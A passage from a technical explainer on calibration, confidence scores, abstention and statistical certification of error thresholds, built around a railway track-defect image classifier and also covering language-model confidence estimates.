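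No choice of bins solves this completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that no method can reliably estimate the squared-gap version of ECE without some assumption about how accuracy varies with the score. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted correction to the scores. Its estimate of the absolute-gap version is unbiased as long as the correction is always in the right direction, even if its size is wrong. Whichever method the railway uses, its ECE is hard to interpret unless the method and the number of bins are reported with it.

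Averaging also hides differences between groups. Suppose 100 images score 0.8, and the classifier is right on all 50 taken in daylight but only 30 of the 50 taken in tunnels. It is right on 80 of the 100, so the gap is zero, although the score is 0.2 too low in daylight and 0.2 too high in tunnels. Classes can differ in the same way, and *Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) recommends calibrating each predicted class separately when some are overconfident and others underconfident. This takes a lot of data for rare classes. The 50 or so defects in a random sample of 10,000 track images come to only about seven per row of the table. The engineer can add more images of defects, but must then weight the results to match the true frequency of defects, because the extra images change the share of right answers in every row.

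Because ECE weights each range of scores by its number of images, it can also hide errors near the threshold. Only 800 of the 10,000 images have scores between 0.8 and 0.95, and they contribute 0.0045 to the total ECE, yet a small change of threshold would affect these images. Only 300 images have scores between 0.8 and 0.9, so the measured accuracy in that range has a margin of error of about five percentage points. An engineer who wants to know how reliable a score of 0.9 is should collect more images with scores near 0.9 and report the gap between score and accuracy there separately.

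The Brier score needs no bins and rewards both properties. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The track classifier's Brier score is about 0.030, while the constant score of 0.95 gets 0.0475. The Brier score therefore sensibly ranks the track classifier above the constant score, whereas ECE ranks them the other way round. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why measures of this type behave this way. Part of the penalty comes from miscalibration, and another part from giving the same score to images with different chances of being right. The Brier score does not separate these parts, so it complements the reliability diagram and the risk-coverage curve but cannot replace them.

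### Over- and underconfidence in image classifiers

Neural networks' reputation for overconfidence comes in large part from tests by Guo and colleagues in 2017. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and smaller design. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Davis quotes a report of an extreme case, a US Air Force target classifier that was right 25% of the time but 90% confident.

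On ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, which was right on 86.2% of images, and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer, which was right on 81.8%. ConvNeXt was more accurate but worse calibrated, with scores that were too low rather than too high. For a railway with a fixed threshold, underconfidence means unnecessary abstentions, which cost money but are safer than the errors that overconfidence lets through.

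The ImageNet results did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on four sets of medical images, ranging from 780 breast ultrasound scans to 109,309 retinal scans. Convolutional designs, whether old or new, were consistently better calibrated than transformers. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on huge collections of similar photographs, though they did not isolate it. Track images probably resemble the medical sets more than ImageNet, because they also have few classes and standardised photography, so a supplier's ImageNet figures would be weak evidence for the railway.

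Zhu and colleagues found that better-calibrated scores are often worse at exposing errors. They trained networks with several methods known to improve calibration, including label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the correct class. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing reduced ResNet-110's AUROC from 90.1% to 81.4%, while accuracy hardly changed (94.3% and 93.9%). The average selective error over all coverages rose from about 1.0% to 2.6%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to lower scores on right answers, which end up closer to the scores on wrong answers.

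Focal loss, which gives more weight in training to examples that are hard to classify, did little harm. It cut ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, while AUROC barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.6%. These results come from small photographs and fairly old networks, but tests on ImageNet with two other networks showed a similar pattern. The results are enough to show that a low ECE should not be accepted as evidence that abstention will work.

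### Language models as classifiers

A language model prompted to name a class can act as a classifier, and it has at least two confidence scores. One is the token probability, which the model computes for the word that names the class. Another is stated confidence, a number such as "95%" that the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that either can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that an evaluation should specify which one it tests.

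*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared such scores on four tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting questions by topic. The averages below are for Qwen3-32B. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is the average accuracy on answered inputs over all abstention rates, so higher is better. Cost is relative to asking for the class alone.

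| Source of the score | ECE | AUROC | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random numbers | 0.223 | 0.482 | 0.652 | 1.0 |
| Token probability | 0.283 | 0.623 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.235 | 0.661 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.296 | 0.573 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Mean stated confidence over four answers | 0.238 | 0.678 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
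| Stated confidence weighted by token probability | 0.234 | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1.7 |

Random numbers used as confidence scores had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than every other score in the table, though they carry no information about which answers are wrong. Stated confidence did better than token probability on ECE and AUROC but worse on the accuracy-rejection curve.

Stated confidence does worse on that curve because the model uses so few numbers. On one set of film reviews it wrote only eight different values, and it gave 95% for more than half of its answers. Withholding 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, but the next available threshold, needed to reach 98%, withheld 39.7%. The method in the last row of the table fills such gaps by averaging over the digits the model might have written. If it wrote "95" but gave the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20%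 chance of being 8, the score becomes 93. With these finer scores, withholding 28.1% of the answers was enough to reach 98%.

Coarse confidence scores can also distort the evaluation. They produce only a few points on an accuracy-rejection curve, and many researchers join these points with straight lines, as if thresholds existed between them. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five established methods both this way and with the curve drawn in steps, which counts only thresholds that exist. Agreement among four answers ranked first with straight lines, scoring 0.808, but last with steps, scoring 0.683.

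Other studies reach different conclusions about stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and African languages. In the African languages, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561, compared with 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Stated confidence ranked answers less well than token probability in both English and the African languages. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that stated confidence is usually less accurate than token probability in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites evidence that language models' token probabilities are fairly well calibrated after initial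 training, but that both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning damage this calibration.

Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which score looks better can depend on how the two are compared, even when the answers are identical. The two scores also seem to contain different information, which would fit the good result from combining them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that signals inside the model Gemma explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what six measures based on token probabilities explained. Many commercial services do not provide token probabilities, so an engineer may have to use stated confidence. When both scores are available, it makes sense to test them on the actual task and in the language of use.

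### Repairing the score

Temperature scaling is the correction that needs the least computation. The engineer divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to fit the calibration set best. Guo and colleagues found the constant in a fraction of a second, and it cut ResNet-110's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Hekler and colleagues also used the method on an underconfident network, ConvNeXt, and reduced its ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%. More elaborate formulas can do worse. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of constants for 100 classes, overfitted the small calibration set and raised the same ResNet-110's ECE to 25.5%.

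Temperature scaling can even make the ranking slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature chosen on separate images lowered the AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The order of images can change only because each score also depends on the logits of the runner-up classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes, in which one image has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first image scores higher at a temperature of 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second scores higher at a temperature of 3 (0.428 against 0.411). Such swaps need particular combinations of logits and are rare.

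Temperature scaling moves all scores in the same direction, so it cannot fix the track classifier, whose scores are too high on hard images and too low on easy ones. Isotonic regression can fix it, by fitting a step function that never decreases and replacing each score with the height of its step. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, a version of isotonic regression gave better calibration than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on the medical images. Isotonic regression also creates ties, because all scores on the same step become equal. Histogram binning, which gives every answer in a bin the same score, creates more of them. With the bins used above, it would give 8,500 track images a score of 0.998, and no threshold could then separate them. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using histogram binning for abstention.

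Even temperature scaling can fail when the calibration set is small. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the set contains no errors, the best fit is a temperature of zero, which turns every score into 1. A classifier with 95% accuracy would make no errors on a set of 50 images about 8% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that scaling can never raise a score. But an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt needs a temperature below 1, so a larger calibration set is the better protection for such networks.

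An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. This improves the ranking itself, because the score falls on images where the networks disagree. The five-network ensemble that did best in Rabanser and Papernot's tests needs about five times as much computing as one network, both in training and for every image afterwards. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, avoids the extra training by combining versions of one network saved at different stages of training. He reports abstention performance that matches or beats the best earlier methods. The classifier still has to run several saved versions on each image, which may be too slow on a moving train.

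A third approach leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to predict its errors. In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) base confidence on the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. The usual score is the probability of the winning class, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. If a cracked rail gets 0.6 for "sound", 0.35 for "cracked" and 0.05 for "fastener missing", the usual score is 0.6 and theirs is 0.35. If their score is above 0.5, the answer must be right, and if it is below one divided by the number of classes, the answer must be wrong. Because the correct class is unknown in operation, the second network learns to estimate this probability from features the classifier has already computed. Its estimates separated right from wrong answers better than the established methods in all their tests.

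The second network can require much less computation than an ensemble, but it needs examples of errors. Zhu and colleagues warn that it may fail when the classifier makes few or no mistakes on its training images, as is often the case with modern networks. The railway would have to set aside more labelled images, and at 95% accuracy it would need 10,000 of them to obtain 500 errors. Even if the railway never installs the second network, training it can help test the classifier's confidence score. Rabanser and Papernot argue that if such a network can predict errors better than the classifier's own score, the score's ranking could still be improved.

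The second network's output also does not estimate the chance that an answer is right. Among images with an output of 0.4, for example, nearly all answers might be right. An engineer who wants both good ranking and a score that can be read as a probability therefore has to improve the ranking first, then calibrate the new score, and repeat the whole test on images not used in either step.

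## How to read a correct answer given with low confidence

At a threshold of 0.9, the track classifier withholds 560 correct answers in every 10,000 images. An inspector who finds one of these usually hasn't found a fault in the confidence score, because many low-confidence answers should be correct, and an engineer can estimate how many.

### How many right answers to expect

If a classifier is calibrated, about 60 of every 100 answers scored 0.6 are right. A single right answer with that score is therefore more likely than a wrong one and doesn't indicate a fault. Ten right answers in a row at that score would be a reason to look closer, because a calibrated classifier would get all ten right only about 0.6% of the time.

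A calibrated classifier is right on at least 80% of the answers it scores between 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, it withholds all of them, so most of its abstentions in that range are unnecessary. The only way to avoid them is to lower the threshold or find a score that more reliably ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

To judge whether 560 correct answers is too many, the engineer compares the classifier's 56 percent accuracy on the 1,000 withheld images with its mean score on them. A mean near 0.56 would fit a calibrated score, and a mean of 0.40 would indicate underconfidence. The actual mean, from the reliability table, is 0.69. A calibrated classifier with those scores would have been right on about 690 of the images, so the track classifier was overconfident on them, even though more than half of its abstentions were unnecessary. With 1,000 images the margin of error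 is about three percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same difference, mean confidence minus accuracy, because expected calibration error gives the size of a gap but not its direction. Much like the track classifier, the language models it tested tended to be underconfident on easy questions and grew more overconfident as the questions got harder. Because the two tendencies nearly cancel over all 10,000 track images, the engineer should calculate the difference for the withheld images alone, and preferably for each range of scores. For example, the track classifier is overconfident when its score is between 0.8 and 0.9, where it is right 73% of the time.

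### Why the score was low

A score of 0.6 can have several causes, and they need different repairs.

The photograph may be ambiguous. To find out, the engineer shows it to several inspectors who work separately and do not see the classifier's answer. If they disagree, a low score is appropriate even when the answer matches the official label. Three inspectors are too few. If 60% of all inspectors would call a faint line a crack and 40% would not, three picked at random would still all agree 28% of the time, and five would all agree 9% of the time. More training photographs of faint lines will not settle such cases, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can. The railway might need a sharper camera or an ultrasound reading.

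Researchers study ambiguity with image collections in which many people label each picture. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses one called CIFAR-10H, where people nearly all agree on some photographs and split widely on others. It argues that training on one label per photograph makes a model falsely confident on the disputed ones. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested how closely a model's uncertainty follows human disagreement on ImageNet. For almost all of the 18 ways of estimating uncertainty they compared, the rank correlation with human disagreement was between 0.37 and 0.46, where 1 would mean that the model and people rank the images identically from clear to doubtful. The highest possible figure is somewhat below 1 because many images tie. A low confidence score is therefore a rather weak sign that people would disagree,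 so the engineer has to ask them to find out.

The official label can also be doubtful. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people relabelled a set of deliberately ambiguous images. They disagreed on about 81% of the images, and on about a third of them the majority chose a different label from the original. If many of the railway's 560 "right" answers were for faint lines, some may count as right only because of who labelled them.

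Another possible cause is a shortage of similar training images. The usual test is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and see whether they disagree. If they do, they may be extrapolating differently from too little data, and the railway should collect and label more images of that kind. *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) describes a way to check this diagnosis by repeatedly gathering more data where the models are uncertain and retraining them. Uncertainty that shrinks came from missing data, and the procedure attributes the rest to the inputs themselves.

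If a model's accuracy in a range of scores is clearly higher than the scores, the model is underconfident in that range, and recalibration fixes this. The track classifier is overconfident below 0.9, so recalibrating it would lower the withheld images' scores further below the threshold.

Underconfidence may be deliberate. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can manipulate its uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. A supplier could, for instance, lower the confidence scores on photographs of a competitor's fasteners. An accuracy test would miss this because the answers would still be right, but a reliability table for those photographs alone would show accuracy far above the scores. Rabanser's defence therefore includes calibration audits.

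Sometimes two classes overlap so much that the classifier divides its score between them. Suppose the railway replaced "cracked" with "hairline crack" and "open crack", and one image scored 0.50 for the first, 0.46 for the second and 0.04 for "sound". The classifier would abstain, although by its own scores the rail has a 96% chance of being cracked. The system can check for this by adding up the scores of all classes that lead to the same action. If the sum passes the threshold, it can send a crew to determine the type of crack. The engineer has to check the calibration of these sums separately, because they can be miscalibrated even when the top score is calibrated. If such splits are common, the railway should merge the classes.

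The last cause, and the easiest to mistake for competence, is luck on an image outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the engineers designed the classifier. Defects are so rare that a classifier that answers "sound" for images that show only fog will nearly always be right. The confidence score does not reliably reveal this, so the engineer has to compare the recorded conditions, such as light, speed and sharpness, with the stated domain. The classifier should abstain outside that domain, whatever the score.

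Something similar happened in eye screening, although the evidence concerns image quality, not low confidence scores. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, human controllers judged 68 photographs of retinas, or 18.6%, too poor to grade, while the software flagged none. The tables with and without the poor images differ by 62 cases. The software agreed with the human graders on 58 of these, or 94%, compared with 88% on the good images. Only four of the 62 had the disease, and the software found two of them. A program that always answered "no disease" would also have been right 58 times. Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the 94% agreement is not evidence that the software could read poor images.

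### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

Many researchers sort these causes into two kinds. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness or missing detail in the inputs. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% and be unsure of that figure because she has little data.

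For an ensemble of $M$ networks, a common formula splits the total into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{data}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge}}$$

Here $p_m$ stands for the probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar p$ for their average. $H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, and $I$ is the remainder, which grows as the networks disagree. Suppose five networks have to choose between "cracked" and "sound". If all five give "cracked" a probability of 0.6, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and all of it is data uncertainty. If three networks give "cracked" a probability of 1 and two give it 0, the average and the total are the same, but all of the uncertainty is now knowledge uncertainty. The classifier abstains in both cases, but the railway would buy a better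 camera in the first and collect more training images in the second.

In practice the formula rarely separates the "data" and "knowledge" parts so neatly. Mucsányi and colleagues applied it to twelve methods on ImageNet and found that the two parts had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. They expected some correlation because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so models know less about them, but estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models should represent uncertainty, cites several studies in which the "data" part detected unfamiliar inputs better than the "knowledge" part, although the theory predicts the opposite.

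Researchers also define knowledge uncertainty in conflicting ways. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a model for which only two possibilities remain, that the answer is certainly yes or that it is certainly no. Its knowledge uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if defined by how many remain. A model that is too simple causes a similar dispute. If an engineer fits a straight line to a curve, more data will not remove the error, but a better model will. Another paper titled *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that such errors inflate estimates of data uncertainty and lower estimates of knowledge uncertainty. A railway that trusted these estimates might give up on a fault it could repair.

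The boundary also depends on what people choose to measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict the result. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also points out that a richer model can make apparent noise predictable.

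Even uncertainty that clearly comes from missing knowledge may not shrink with more data of the same kind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example in which all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, but the question concerns a second region, where one unknown bit determines every label. Only data from the second region can reveal that bit, and one label is enough. On the railway, a million more photographs of dry rail may reveal nothing about how cracks look when wet. Young also shows that if a small share of the data comes from the second region, the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one image in 100,000 shows the relevant condition, another 10,000 random images will probably include none, so the railway has to seek out images of that condition.

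Young's results also weaken the case for the ensemble test. With some kinds of training, the networks' disagreement falls to zero even though real uncertainty remains. With others, the disagreement reflects only the scale of the random starting values. Agreement among five networks therefore cannot prove that the training data were sufficient.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision instead, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. With the earlier penalties of 10 points for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, giving an answer scored 0.6 would lose 4 points on average if the score is calibrated. Abstaining would lose only 1, so the uncertainty is 1 point. An ultrasound reading that always settled the question would reduce the expected loss for that image by up to 1 point. The railway can use this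 to decide which additional measurements to pay for without first deciding what kind of uncertainty it has.

The older distinction between uncertainty from noisy data and uncertainty from limited training still has some use. Kirchhof and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with chatbots, accept that estimating the two separately has been useful in structured tasks such as classification. The estimates can suggest whether to try a better camera or more training images. But a certifier should not accept a classifier's own estimates as proof of why a score was low. The tests with inspectors, new data and recorded conditions are better evidence.

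### How an assessor should count the answer

An assessor who grades the track classifier has to choose among at least five ways to handle its 1,000 abstentions.

| Treatment of abstentions | Calculation | Resulting "accuracy" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count all as right | 9,940 / 10,000 | 99.4% |
| Leave them out | 8,940 / 9,000 | 99.3% |
| Grade the withheld answers as if given | 9,500 / 10,000 | 95.0% |
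| Count as right only if the withheld answer was wrong | 9,380 / 10,000 | 93.8% |
| Count all as wrong | 8,940 / 10,000 | 89.4% |

A firearms examiner who compares two cartridge cases may conclude that they came from the same gun, that they came from different guns, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Forensic scientists have argued over how to count the inconclusive results. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) review eight articles on the question and find nearly every possible rule among them.

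Leaving out inconclusive results can be seriously misleading. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, discuss an earlier study with a false-positive rate of 1%. When the cartridge cases came from different guns, examiners correctly recognised this in 65% of comparisons and called another 34% inconclusive. Without the inconclusive results, the false-positive rate implies that they were correct 99% of the time. Swofford and colleagues give the extreme case, a method that always returns "inconclusive" and so has an error rate of zero.

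Accuracy without abstention also doesn't show whether a classifier gives its wrong answers lower scores. Suppose a second track classifier is also 95% accurate but assigns its scores at random. If it abstained on 1,000 images, it would withhold about 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the other 450 wrong answers would reach the rest of the system. The first classifier lets through only 60, yet both get 95% in the third row of the table.

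Khokhar and colleagues count a withheld right answer as lost availability. They also want the assessor to report what share of abstentions fell on wrong answers, which is 44% for the track classifier. At a million images a year, staff would check about 56,000 photographs that the classifier had already judged correctly. Medical services face the same loss. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a study in which the software classified 36% of retinal images as ungradable and the ophthalmologist only 16%. But the loss alone does not show that the threshold is too high. Lowering the track classifier's threshold to 0.8 would recover 220 right answers but also release 80 more wrong ones, more than doubling the number of wrong answers let through.

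An assessor can also regard the abstentions as proper caution, because nobody knew at the time which answers were right. This can be tested using the penalties of 10 points for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention. For the 300 images scored between 0.8 and 0.9, abstaining incurs 300 points, while answering would incur 800 because 80 of the answers were wrong. Abstaining was therefore the better policy for the whole group, including the 220 images on which the classifier was right. For the 500 images scored between 0.90 and 0.95, abstaining would incur 500 points and answering incurs 450, so abstaining on those would be too cautious. An assessor can use this comparison to defend or criticise caution over a range of scores, but cannot judge it from the result on one image.

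Some forensic scientists have proposed that a panel of experts should decide, case by case, whether the evidence justified an inconclusive result. Guyll and colleagues point out that panels can change their minds or be wrong about the facts, and could mark a true conclusion as incorrect because they considered the evidence too thin. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, count inconclusive results as neither errors nor correct decisions. Swofford and colleagues separate whether an examiner followed the method from how well the method distinguishes the cases. This separation works well for a classifier. All 560 unnecessary abstentions followed the rule, since every score was below 0.9, but they are also a drawback of the rule.

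A stricter assessor might give the 560 answers no safety credit because a slightly different photograph could have reversed them. Khokhar and colleagues mention a related idea for detecting errors, which is that a correct decision should stay the same after small changes to the input. The engineer could make 20 copies of each withheld image with small changes in brightness, angle or sharpness. If the answer stays the same in 19 copies, it is fairly robust. If it stays the same in only 11, it was probably partly due to chance. The changes must not remove the evidence, because enough blur will erase a hairline crack and make "sound" a reasonable answer. A stable answer can also be wrong, so the test can only lower an assessor's opinion of an answer.

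Experiments with damaged images give the stricter assessor some support. Mucsányi and colleagues found that image corruption at the second of five levels of severity cut accuracy on ImageNet by 27%. Hekler and colleagues, who class that level as mild, applied 19 types of corruption at all five levels. As the damage increased, accuracy fell, but the newer models became better calibrated. They were underconfident on clean images, and the damage raised their confidence relative to their accuracy. Recalibration on clean images removed that initial underconfidence. For the model EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. Some abstentions that look unnecessary on clean images may therefore protect the railway in bad conditions. These figures are averages over all answers, so the railway still has to test its own withheld images.

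A simpler reason to give the 560 correct answers no safety credit is that the system never acted on them. All 1,000 images went to the fallback, so safety depends on how well the fallback handles them. The correct answers should not count against safety either. They would matter if the railway wanted to lower the threshold, but it would then also need evidence about the wrong answers that the lower threshold would release.

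Medical researchers often go further and count every indeterminate result as an error. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this "intention to diagnose" rule so that studies do not overestimate accuracy. An indeterminate result counts as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* re-examined 26 studies of heart scans and found that one way of handling unreadable scans lowered the estimated specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the test clears), while another lowered the estimated sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom it detects). *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, a study of ChatGPT on 300 masses, reports its results both with inconclusive responses counted as errors and with them excluded.

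For the track classifier, the medical rule gives the 89.4% in the last row of the table. This figure is a fair measure of how much work the classifier can do alone, but it greatly overstates the danger because it treats a photograph sent to an inspector as equivalent to an undetected crack.

Swofford and colleagues conclude that no pair of error rates is enough, and that a report should give the rate of every outcome for each true state. For the railway, this means a table with one row for sound rails and one for each type of defect, and columns for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The assessor can then apply any of the counting rules and see how often the classifier abstains for each rail condition.

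That last point can matter for safety. In the raw counts of Guyll and colleagues, examiners called 36% of different-gun comparisons inconclusive, but only 6% of same-gun comparisons, so an inconclusive result was evidence that the guns were different. If the track classifier abstained on 60% of defective rails and 10% of sound ones, about 3% of the withheld images would show a defect, compared with 0.5% of all images. An inspector who receives the withheld images would find about six times as many defects as in a random batch of the same size, even though most of the classifier's withheld answers may have been right.

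## Setting the threshold and proving that it meets the limit

With a threshold of 0.9, the track classifier gave 60 wrong answers among 9,000, a selective error of 0.67%. Another 9,000 answers on the same track would contain a different number of errors, perhaps 50 or 75. A railway with a 1% limit on selective error therefore has to work out how far chance could have lowered the measured rate before it accepts 0.67% as proof.

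### Choosing a threshold and testing it on fresh images

The railway first chooses a threshold, from the costs of errors and abstentions or by trying several values on a set of labelled images. It then freezes the threshold, the classifier and any correction to the score, and counts errors on images that nobody used for the choice. When several thresholds have similar true error rates, the one with the fewest errors in a sample often did so well partly by chance. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, warns that a threshold matched to the limit on one set of data can exceed it on new data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) found that rules of thumb for abstention by language models exceeded the target error in 7.5–12.5% of settings.

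The usual calculation on the fresh images is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors. For $E$ errors among $n$ answers, it is the rate $u$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{E}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = \delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $E$ or fewer errors if the true rate is $u$, and $\delta$ is 0.05 for a statistical assurance of 95%. For 60 errors in 9,000 answers, $u$ is about 0.83%. The classifier therefore meets a limit of 1% but not one of 0.8%, although its measured error is below both.

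A certifier can turn this into a maximum number of errors before the test begins. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the bound meets the limit exactly when a classifier whose true error rate equals the limit would have a probability of no more than $\delta$ of making that few errors. With 9,000 answers, the classifier may make at most 74 errors to pass a 1% limit and 57 to pass a 0.8% limit.

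Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the exact binomial bound is the tightest possible here and that general-purpose bounds such as Hoeffding's are looser. Hoeffding's bound doesn't adjust for how rare the errors are, and for the track classifier it gives 1.96%. A railway that used it would reject a classifier that passes comfortably under the exact calculation.

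The 95% assurance holds for a single test. It weakens if a supplier can retest after a failure. With five fresh tests, a classifier just over the limit has up to a 23% chance of passing at least one. The certifier should therefore ask how many tests the supplier has run.

The formula also assumes that each image is drawn independently and at random from the conditions of use. Ten photographs of the same crack are closer to one independent case than to ten. The bound does not cover conditions that the test images do not represent.

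### The shortage of defects

A random sample of 10,000 images contains only about 50 defects, which is far too few to test the 1% limit on missed defects. Even if the classifier labelled none of the 50 as sound, the bound would be 5.8%, the rate $u$ at which $(1-u)^{50} = 0.05$. To support the 1% limit with no misses, the railway needs 299 defects, because $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05.

A test that allows no misses also fails many good classifiers. The table shows how often a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass tests of different sizes.

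| Misses allowed | Defects needed to support 1% | Chance that the classifier passes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% |

If one image in 200 shows a defect, the smallest of these tests requires about 60,000 random images and the largest almost 390,000. The railway can avoid collecting most of these by deliberately seeking out images of defects, since the miss rate is calculated only from defects. But the defects it collects have to resemble those that trains run over. Maintenance records may contain too many large cracks, because those are the ones people found.

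### Searching many thresholds

A railway with few labelled images may want to use the same images to find the best threshold and to prove that it meets the limit. If it calculated a separate 95% bound for each of 100 thresholds and picked one that passed, the chance of accepting a threshold that doesn't meet the limit could be well above 5%. Two published procedures address this problem.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, is a binary search. The engineer sorts the images by score and calculates the bound at a threshold halfway down the list. If the bound is below the limit, the next threshold admits more images. Otherwise it admits fewer. For $m$ images the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps, and the engineer divides the permitted failure probability equally among them. With 10,000 track images there are 14 steps, so $\delta$ is 0.0036 at each step instead of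 0.05. This raises the bound at a threshold of 0.9 only slightly, from 0.83% to about 0.93%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network that was wrong on 6.5% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They set an error limit of 1% with 99.9% assurance, and the resulting classifier answered 79% of fresh test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. With a limit of 2%, it answered 85% and was wrong on 1.5% of those.

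Their proof has a weak point. At each step they apply a bound meant for a threshold fixed in advance, although every threshold after the first depends on earlier results from the same images. The test results show no sign of a problem, but a cautious certifier could ask them to test the final threshold once more on fresh images.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the difficulty by listing the candidate thresholds beforehand and testing, for each one, the hypothesis that its true error exceeds the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error were exactly at the limit, so a small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

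The simplest way to combine the tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. For the track classifier at 0.9, the p-value against a 1% limit is about 0.0005. This threshold would pass if it were one of seven candidates, where the cut-off is 0.007, but fail if it were one of a thousand, where the cut-off is 0.00005. The railway would then need a stricter threshold and have to accept more abstentions, only because it had listed more candidates.

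Fixed-sequence testing removes this penalty. The engineer tests the thresholds in a set order, usually from strict to lenient, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The track classifier passes at 0.95, with 15 errors in 8,500 answers, and again at 0.90. At 0.80 it makes 140 errors in 9,300 answers, more than 1%, so testing stops and the railway uses 0.90.

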